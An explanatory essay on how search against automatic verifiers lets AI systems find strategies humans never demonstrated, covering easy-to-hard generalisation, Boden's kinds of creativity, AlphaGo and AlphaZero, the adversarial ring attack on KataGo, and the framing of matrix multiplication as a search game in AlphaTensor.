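# Search against automated verifiers as a source of strategies humans never demonstrated

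## Hard problems that need strategies nobody has shown

Most AI systems learn their skills from people. Two common methods are to train a model to imitate human moves, solutions or text, and to train it towards the answers that people rate highly. Both methods need someone who can solve the problem or at least recognise a good solution. Search against an automatic verifier does not need a person to judge each solution. A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed solution, such as the rules of chess, a set of tests for a computer program, or software that checks a formal proof line by line. Search means generating many candidates and using the verifier's results to choose which to keep, extend or learn from. Because those results do not depend on whether a human ever thought of the candidate, search can in principle find strategies that no person has demonstrated.

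### Easy-to-hard generalisation

The more familiar hope for problems beyond human judgement is easy-to-hard generalisation, or transfer, in which a model that people trained or supervised only on easier problems performs well on hard ones. Supervision could then be limited to work that people can mark reliably, such as school algebra, even if the model is meant for work they cannot, such as proving an open conjecture. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on a small scale with competition mathematics, supplying human solutions for the three easier levels and only the questions for the two harder ones. A model that had learned to judge easy solutions also helped to pick out correct answers to the hard questions. This differs from weak-to-strong generalisation, where the hard problems have labels but the labels are unreliable.

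But "hard" covers two quite different situations. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, has clear examples of both. In one, a model that has learned to count the rectangles inside a regular octagon is given a regular dodecagon, which has more rectangles to count but requires the same method.

Suppose a model has practised on cubic equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0. A standard recipe solves these by listing the fractions whose numerator divides the constant term and whose denominator divides the leading coefficient, trying each one, and factoring the equation once one fits. The model then meets a harder problem, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The recipe offers only ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them fits, so running it more carefully would not help. The substitution x = t − 2/t works. Most of the terms cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, and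 multiplying by t⁵ gives a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, so x is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, about 0.196. The substitution is a new strategy for this model, meaning a method that does not appear in the demonstrations it learned from, rather than a better execution of one that does.

Training on easy problems transfers fairly well to harder ones when "harder" means "longer". *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that almost every method it used to train models on simple instances also improved their results on complex ones, except plain imitation of worked solutions. The gains fell to about zero or below when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Transfer is also limited when only difficulty changes. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues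 (2025) sorted six benchmarks into ten bands of difficulty and found that training on one band helped less as the test band moved further away. They also found that human measures of difficulty poorly matched what language models found difficult, so a supervisor who picks "easy" training problems by human standards may pick ones that are hard for the model.

The OMEGA experiments had much less success with new strategies. OMEGA trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, by rewarding correct answers to about a thousand problems per setting. Accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on harder logic puzzles of a familiar type, but stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new tactic. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from simple variants on which the old tactic still worked. On matrix problems, accuracy fell by 30 points from the 70% the model had scored before training. These results come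 from a 2025 paper on a small model, so the exact numbers are probably a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

The reason behind them seems more general. In a longer problem of a known kind, each step resembles one the model has practised, and the main danger is that errors accumulate. A model that is right 95% of the time per step gets three steps right in about 86% of attempts and ten in about 60%, which is a fairly gentle decline. When a problem needs a new strategy, results on easy problems may give no information about whether a model can find it. Imagine two models, one that knows only the recipe of listing fractions and one that would also think of the substitution. Both score full marks on the cubics, so a supervisor who sees only cubics cannot tell them apart, and training on cubics does not favour the second. Such training may even strengthen the recipe at the expense of the alternatives,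 which is how OMEGA explains the drop on matrix problems.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

OMEGA took its categories from the British philosopher Margaret Boden, whose distinctions help describe how new a strategy is. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, separates combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combination joins familiar ideas that nobody had linked, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration finds new ideas within what she calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules. Transformation alters or drops one of those rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. The chemist Kekulé, for example, had to drop the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

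Transformation should not be the standard a new strategy has to meet. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies the most celebrated move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as exploration because the move obeyed the rules of Go. Boden herself held that professional artists and scientists spend nearly all their time exploring.

She also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. She acknowledged that no sharp line divides exploring from transforming, because any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was not possible before. Whether the quintic equation above is a case of transforming depends on whose space one means. OMEGA counts the substitution as "transformative" because the model has to abandon its tactic, although mathematicians already know the trick and it does not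 change algebra.

Search against a fixed verifier can abandon every human habit about how to reach a solution, but it cannot change what counts as one. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns Boden's kinds of creativity into search operations, describes transformational reasoning as changing the rules that define which solutions are admissible, and a fixed verifier holds those rules constant. Boden made a related complaint about BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. Their designers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. Boden said the programs were "spoon-fed" the questions, whereas the historical breakthrough was to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all.

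### The search loop

Search runs in a cycle. A proposer, which may be a language model or a routine that makes random changes, produces candidates. The verifier checks them, and a selection rule keeps the ones that pass or score well. The system then learns from these candidates, either by using them as starting points for the next round or by adjusting the proposer to produce similar ones more often. Some systems skip this last stage and sample until something passes.

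Genetic algorithms, which Boden describes, are an old form of the cycle. They make random changes to a program's rules and use an automatic score, called a fitness function, to choose the parents of the next generation. In 1991 the artist Karl Sims ran a similar process with a person in place of the verifier. His system showed the person twelve images at a time, and the person chose one or two for breeding. Sims could not write a fitness function because he did not know in advance which visual properties to favour, so the process could run only as fast as a person could look at the images.

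Imitation learning counts a better move that no human made as an error, because its target is what the human did. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued on similar grounds that models trained only on a given body of text could achieve at most combinational or exploratory creativity. Search rewards an unfamiliar move that passes the verifier as much as a familiar one. But a model may learn nothing from a million failed attempts at search, while imitation gives it something to learn from every example. Many systems therefore combine the two, using imitation to train a model that proposes guesses worth checking.

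The unfamiliar solutions that search finds are sometimes unwanted. Boden recounts how a team at the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to try to evolve an oscillator in real hardware. It instead produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up and modified the signal from a nearby computer monitor, a strategy nobody had shown it. Such surprises are unlikely with an exact checker, which determines whether a solution meets the stated requirement, but much more likely with a proxy score, which usually tracks the real goal but can diverge from it. Any verifier with gaps can also produce false accepts, which are wrong solutions that it passes.

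### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

The cycle is worthwhile only if checking takes little work. Finding the root of the quintic took an insight, but confirming that 0.196 is very nearly a root takes only a few multiplications. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares the difficulty of solving and checking across a range of tasks. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. A claim that some new diet is healthy takes seconds to make and years to test.

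Wei derives what he calls the verifier's law from this asymmetry. It states that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's true quality, and the reward is continuous, so it can rank many solutions to the same problem.

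"Proportional" should be read loosely, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that nearly all of them were easy to check. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Factoring a large number has the first four properties but is still hard. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but a wrong guess gives almost no hint of where the right one lies, so the problem lacks the fifth property.

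Easy checks often depend on earlier human work, as Wei acknowledges. A competition answer is easy to mark with an answer key, and code is quick to judge once somebody has written good tests. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a problem whose solutions can themselves be checked from a set of related problems that can be checked only because the answers are already known. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so a model trained against answer keys has to transfer what it learned, and its developers still depend on easy-to-hard generalisation. When an unsolved problem has its own checker, search can work on it directly. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he calls a clever form of guess-and-check. The purpose of such a search is to fit a single problem as tightly as possible, which is normally a fault in machine learning.

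### Six steps, one chance in a hundred each

A search can need far fewer attempts when the verifier checks each step instead of only the finished solution. If a solution takes six steps and the proposer has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing each one correctly, the chance of guessing all six is (1/100)⁶, or one in 10¹². A search that checks only finished solutions therefore needs about 10¹² attempts on average. If the verifier confirms each step and the system keeps the correct ones, it needs about 100 tries per step, or 600 in total. At a thousand tries a second, the first search takes about 32 years and the second takes less than a second.

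If each of n steps has probability p of being guessed correctly, search takes an average of (1/p)ⁿ attempts when the checker confirms only the complete solution, and n/p when it confirms each step. At p = 1/100, adding a seventh step multiplies the first number by 100 and adds 100 to the second. For six steps, a checker that also confirms the halfway point reduces the search from 10¹² attempts to two blocks of three steps, at a million attempts each. Training that raises the chance per step from one in 100 to one in 10 also reduces the all-or-nothing search to a million attempts. A model trained on a great deal of human mathematics can therefore make an all-or-nothing checker usable, which is one reason it is hard to separate what search found from what people contributed.

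If the proposer has no chance of producing the fourth step, both searches run forever. A chance of one in 10¹² is little better in practice, because a system whose attempts all fail has nothing to learn from. Wei suggests that averaging pass-or-fail rewards over many problems can stand in for a continuous reward. But on a set of problems this hard the average is zero, and if easier problems are mixed in, only those change the average.

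The example also makes step-by-step checking look more useful than it usually is. It assumes that the checker can identify which steps lead to the solution, and exact checkers mostly cannot. The rules of chess permit blunders, and a proof checker accepts valid steps that don't help prove the theorem. Feedback on whether a step makes progress usually has to come from another source, often a learned evaluator, a model trained to judge solutions, which can be wrong.

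### Three questions for every case

The new part of a solution may be a longer run of a known method, a combination of known ideas, or a method absent from everything the system learned from. Specialists may already know it even if it is new to the system.

Humans nearly always choose the problem and build the checker. They may also provide the notation, the starting solution, the training text or a hint about where to look.

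A proof checker can guide a search by returning verdicts on thousands of partial attempts while a system works, or it can only certify the finished proof. Its approval is equally reliable in both cases, but its role in the discovery is very different. Using it to pick the one correct proof out of a thousand finished attempts falls somewhere between. A rough test is whether the system would have produced the same solution with the checker switched off until the end. If so, the checker only certified the result.

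## AlphaZero: play learned from the rules of the game

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that this network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he called the program creative, in a remark quoted on the website of its developer, Google DeepMind.

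A program that only copied people would almost never have played move 37. AlphaGo played it because its search rated it higher than the moves its network predicted a human would make.

### How search reached move 37

AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network, first trained on expert human games, gave each legal move a probability. The value network, trained on the results of games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search combined the two by running many simulations from the current position, each following a line of moves until it reached a position the search had not yet examined. The search evaluated that position using both the value network and a fast, crude simulated game played to the end, then used the result to update its estimate of every move along the line.

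At each position on the way, a simulation has to choose which move to follow. It takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average assessment of the positions reached through move a so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, known as its prior. N(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q.

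Suppose a position is even, so that Q is 0, and the favourite move has a prior of 0.5 while a strange move has a prior of 0.0001. Leaving other moves aside, the formula sends about 5,000 simulations to the favourite before it sends one to the strange move. If that simulation gives a poor assessment, the search goes back to the favourite. If the assessment is clearly better than the favourite's average, the next simulations also follow the strange move. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so the strange move would need about 5,000 more simulations to be played, and its average would have to stay ahead throughout.

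The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* also concludes that, in the real game, Q must have been very high to make up for such a low prior. It adds that the simulations involved random sampling, so the same trained program might not have found the move every time. The human games made AlphaGo slow to consider move 37, but what it had learned from self-play led the search to choose it.

### Training without human games

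*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) removed human games from training. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalized it into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

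Both programs use a single network in place of AlphaGo's two. It takes a position s and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v:

(p, v) = f(s)

The network's parameters, θ, start at random values. The program plays a game against itself, running a tree search before every move with the selection rule above. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training and AlphaZero ran 800. The search no longer uses crude simulated games, so v alone assesses each new position. When the search ends, the share of visits each move received becomes its probability in a new set, π. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own p, because the search has looked ahead. The program picks its move from π and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

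Each position from the game becomes a training example, consisting of the position, π and z. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The middle term is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term keeps the parameters small to prevent overfitting. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

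The middle term of the loss trains the network to match the search's move probabilities, π. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.01 and the search gave it 0.6. That move contributes −0.6 × log 0.01, or about 2.8, to the loss. Raising the network's probability to 0.5 cuts the contribution to about 0.4. The next time the position arises, the search will try the move almost at once and can spend its simulations on what comes after. An imitation learner's loss has the same kind of term, but with the human's move in place of π.

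A search guided by a bad network could ignore a good move indefinitely. To prevent this, the designers replaced a quarter of the prior at the start of each training search with random noise, which boosts a different handful of moves each time. To vary the games, they also had the program choose its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each move.

The rules, which determine the legal moves and the result, are the only outside input to this cycle. The result is an all-or-nothing check at the end of a long game, and a program has no realistic chance of guessing a couple of hundred good moves in a row. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is exactly as weak as the learner. Every training game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so there is always some success to learn from. The forecast v, a learned evaluator whose only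 source of truth is the rules, then turns the final result into feedback on each move.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were given no advice about which moves are good, but their designers still contributed a good deal. Among these contributions, the AlphaGo Zero paper lists perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring system that works on unfinished positions, a network shaped like the board, and the symmetry of Go under rotation and reflection. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, which chess lacks. The designers also took the network's structure from image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically.

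### Ratings and match scores

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, a successor to the version that played Lee, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

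| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

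The last two rows of the table use the same trained network. Without lookahead, simply playing the move it rates highest, the network is a little weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion. Five seconds of search per move adds 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although nobody could measure such odds directly. The gap understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves from earlier searches.

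AlphaZero played 100-game matches against the strongest programs in chess, shogi and Go. It beat Stockfish in chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, Elmo in shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in Go with 60 wins and 40 losses. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which evaluated positions using features that people designed. AlphaZero's network was slower but focused the search on far fewer moves.

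AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but that training used a great deal of computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess over the full nine hours of training. Using the rules to check a game takes almost no computation, and the method depends heavily on that.

### Predicting human moves and playing well

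The AlphaGo Zero paper directly compares imitation with search. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then paired it with a similar search. On a separate set of professional games, this network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

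The self-taught network played better than the human-trained one despite predicting expert moves less accurately, so strong play is not just a matter of predicting experts. The self-taught network was also better at forecasting who had won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's text gives that result to the human-trained network, but its table of errors shows the opposite.) This comparison is less fair than the one on moves, because the researchers gave forecasts very little weight when training the human-trained network, to stop it memorising results.

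Differences in training data also weaken the comparison. The human games came from an online server and were mostly played by amateurs, while the self-taught network could generate as many new games as it needed. Part of its advantage may therefore come from more and better data. An imitator trained on millions of professional games would presumably have done better, but its training would still not have favored moves that professionals avoid.

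### How much of the play was new

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, made the strongest statement about the novelty of machine Go after he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

The prediction figures suggest that AlphaGo Zero departed only partly from human play. The network had never seen a human game, but it chose the professional's move in about half of all positions. The larger network, trained for 40 days, agreed with professionals slightly more often than the three-day one, at 51.3%, so AlphaGo Zero did not move steadily further from human play as it got stronger.

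During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, and often stopped using them after a while. After 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often contained a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals, and it later replaced this with a previously unknown variation. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which a player extends a threatened chain of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training.

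AlphaZero likewise found the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them often during training. In both games, the program independently rediscovered much of what humans already knew.

### Human concepts inside the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored them on many concepts, such as king safety, piece mobility, and whether a player still has both bishops. Then they trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict each score from the network's internal activity at every layer and at many stages of training. If the probe predicts king safety better from an inner layer than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something related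 to it.

Many concepts passed this test, and a second training run produced them in much the same way. Early in training, AlphaZero's forecasts depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. Its preferences among openings did not follow the historical development of human opening play.

The probes could detect only the concepts the researchers chose to test for. They predicted most of these imperfectly, so the network's version differs somewhat from the human one. That difference could be a new idea, an approximation or noise. McGrath and colleagues also point out that a probe shows a correlation. The network may contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move.

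### Teaching four grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find what such probes would miss. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In these positions, the program had learned something recently and the answer was unlikely to be simple.

For each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's internal activity. If z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one, they looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that

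v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. This means that the chosen line always contains at least as much of the concept as the rejected one. For a concept that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether the concept a vector represented could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it. That version studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that scored highly for the concept, then faced new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

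They then compared AlphaZero's games with human games, using 17,184 positions from each. In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, and the activity from human games along 7,857. They kept only concepts they could rebuild more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

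This is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds, because the network trained on its own games and may represent positions like those in them in more detail. A concept could also be rare in human games because players know it and dislike it.

The more persuasive part of the study involved the grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

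| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved. The percentages correspond to 12 or 16 puzzles per player in each stage, so together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's gain was one puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the program's style or from easier puzzles in the last stage. But the players received very little teaching, only a few examples per concept, and had already spent their lives studying chess.

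One of the puzzles gives some idea of what kind of novelty this was. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. Players already know this kind of provocation. The less familiar part came several moves later, in a variation where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and simply continues developing. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

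Another concept did not transfer. It involved giving up material for space and leaving the king in the centre longer than people like to. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the lesson, but missed it in another one afterwards.

Schut and colleagues concluded that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of chess. AlphaZero gives less weight to piece values and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In Boden's terms, this is combinational and exploratory creativity. The strategies still count as new because AlphaZero learned without demonstrations and world-class players missed most of the moves.

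### Human Go after AlphaGo

Human players changed their play a lot after seeing AlphaGo's moves, which suggests that the moves were new to them. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program similar to AlphaGo became available. Within two years, move quality had risen by about two percentage points, and younger players improved much more than older ones.

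Shin and colleagues tested whether the programs were responsible for Go players' improvement by looking at players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs. Those players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. In a separate analysis, Shin and colleagues found that human moves became more novel after such programs appeared, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. The increase in novelty was clearest in the openings of games played between 2018 and 2021.

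But a human player's novel move may not be their own idea. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of matches and found a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans choose the same moves as an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. This looks a lot like copying, which makes the findings poor evidence that people became more inventive, although some players may well have built on what they copied. It doesn't weaken the case that the programs found something new, since people could hardly have copied so much if they already played that way.

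The change may also be smaller than it seemed at the time. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that shifts in Go openings look less alien when compared with earlier shifts in the game's history, which happened without computers.

### A closed world with a perfect simulator

Board games suit this method unusually well because both players see everything, the rules never change, and a computer can play out any sequence of moves exactly, with very little computation. In medicine or politics, nobody can restart the same situation millions of times and compare the outcomes. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games of this type.

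The method has also worked beyond board games, on other problems that have exact checkers. AlphaTensor used it to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaProof used it to search for formal proofs. These results show that the problem doesn't have to be a game people play, but the method still needs a reliable check that takes little compute.

The word "general" in the AlphaZero paper's title describes the algorithm rather than the networks it trained. The same algorithm learned three games with almost the same settings, but it trained a separate network from scratch for each, using that game's rules and tens of millions of new self-play games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

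### The ring attack on KataGo

Programs trained this way can have serious weaknesses even in the game they have mastered. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned from self-play and is far stronger than any human. The most effective attack captures a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It works even when KataGo runs up to 10 million simulations per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

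KataGo misjudged the position in these games. The rules of Go scored the games correctly, so the verifier did not make a false accept. In self-play the opponent plays like the learner, so positions that neither side tends to play towards rarely come up, and the network gets little training in evaluating them. Extra search gives limited protection because most simulations end in an evaluation by the same network.

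KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against a version from December 2023 that used 4,096 simulations per move. The developers added examples of that attack, and the researchers trained another attacker, which aimed at a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 that used 65,536 simulations per move. The defences lowered the success rate compared with the original attack, but variations on the same idea still beat each new version more than half the time. The researchers say a human could easily play these positions correctly.

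This limits what we can conclude from the match scores. Beating every strong opponent shows that a program chooses well in the positions strong opponents produce, but it is much weaker evidence about positions an opponent picks to cause trouble. The ring attack is also a good example of what search can find. The researchers trained a program to win under the ordinary rules of Go, and it found a winning plan that KataGo's self-play had missed and that people could then learn.

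### Whether human data sets a ceiling

The AlphaGo Zero paper warned that human data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. In 2025 its first author, David Silver, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally that learning from human data keeps a system close to what humans already know. To get far beyond that, they argued, a system must learn mainly from its own experience.

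The evidence from Go supports the claim that human data limits how well a system can play if the system only imitates, but it is less clear for systems that start from human data and then search. AlphaGo learned from human games and still found move 37. AlphaGo Master also started from human games and beat the best professionals 60–0, so any limit from the human data was well above human level. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed features and crude simulated games that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, so the human games may account for only part of that margin.

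Human data also helps a search get its first successes. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game without that help, because even two random players produce a winner every time. But random symbols almost never form a proof of a hard theorem, so a search for proofs may need to start from human work, even if that makes it less likely to try some good ideas at first.

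## AlphaTensor and the search for shorter matrix multiplication

AlphaTensor applied AlphaZero's method to a problem mathematicians had studied for fifty years, which is how to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices, A and B, uses eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the product C. For example, the top-left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough.

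### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's method multiplies combinations of entries from A by combinations of entries from B, then adds or subtracts the results to form C.

| Product | From A | From B | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ + c₂₂ |
| m₂ | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | c₂₁ − c₂₂ |
| m₃ | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | c₁₂ + c₂₂ |
| m₄ | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | c₁₁ + c₂₁ |
| m₅ | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | c₁₂ − c₁₁ |
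| m₆ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | c₂₂ |
| m₇ | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | c₁₁ |

A minus sign in the last column means the method subtracts the product from that entry. For example, c₁₂ is m₃ + m₅, or a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct value.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four, so it seems inefficient for small matrices. It saves work on large ones because the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 1,024×1,024 matrix, for example, splits into four 512×512 blocks. Strassen's method replaces eight block multiplications with seven, then does the same within each of those seven. After ten levels, the number of multiplications has fallen from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

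A scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with r multiplications can be applied recursively to N×N matrices, with work that grows as N to the power logₙ r. The exponent is 3 for the schoolbook method and log₂ 7, or about 2.807, for Strassen's. For 4×4 matrices, two levels of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method.

Mathematicians later proved that six multiplications are not enough for 2×2 matrices, and that every scheme with seven is essentially Strassen's. For 3×3 matrices, Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, and nobody has found one with 22.

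### An algorithm as a sum of simple terms

The table above also shows how to fill a 4×4×4 cube that has one cell for each choice of an entry from A, one from B and one from C. A cell holds 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is a term in that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. This cube is the matrix multiplication tensor, and it is the same whatever numbers the matrices contain.

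Each row of the table fills a cube of its own, in which every cell is the product of three coefficients, one from each column. In the row for m₃, the cell for a₁₁, b₂₂ and c₁₂ is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. In the row for m₅, the same cell is +1, so the two cancel. A cube built this way from three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, is called a rank-one term and written u ⊗ v ⊗ w. Strassen's method is correct because his seven terms add up to the target tensor, T, in all 64 cells:

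T = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ v⁽¹⁾ ⊗ w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽⁷⁾ ⊗ v⁽⁷⁾ ⊗ w⁽⁷⁾

Any set of terms with this sum gives a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per term, so finding a faster algorithm means finding fewer terms with the same sum. The smallest possible number of terms is the rank of the tensor.

The check is exact and takes very little work. It means computing the sum in each of 4,096 cells for 4×4 matrices, and 15,625 for 5×5. With whole numbers or fractions there is no rounding, so the checking program could accept a wrong answer only if it had a bug. Finding a short sum is much harder. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

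### A game for one player

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this problem into a game that starts with the target tensor. On each move, the player chooses u, v and w and subtracts their term from what remains. The player tries to reach a cube of zeros in as few moves as possible, and the moves that reach it form a correct algorithm.

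Each move subtracts one point, so a game finished in 47 moves scores −47. If the player runs out of moves first, the program also subtracts an upper bound on the number of terms the remainder would still need, calculated from the ranks of the cube's flat slices. A failed game that came close therefore scores better than one that did not, whereas the checks described earlier were all-or-nothing.

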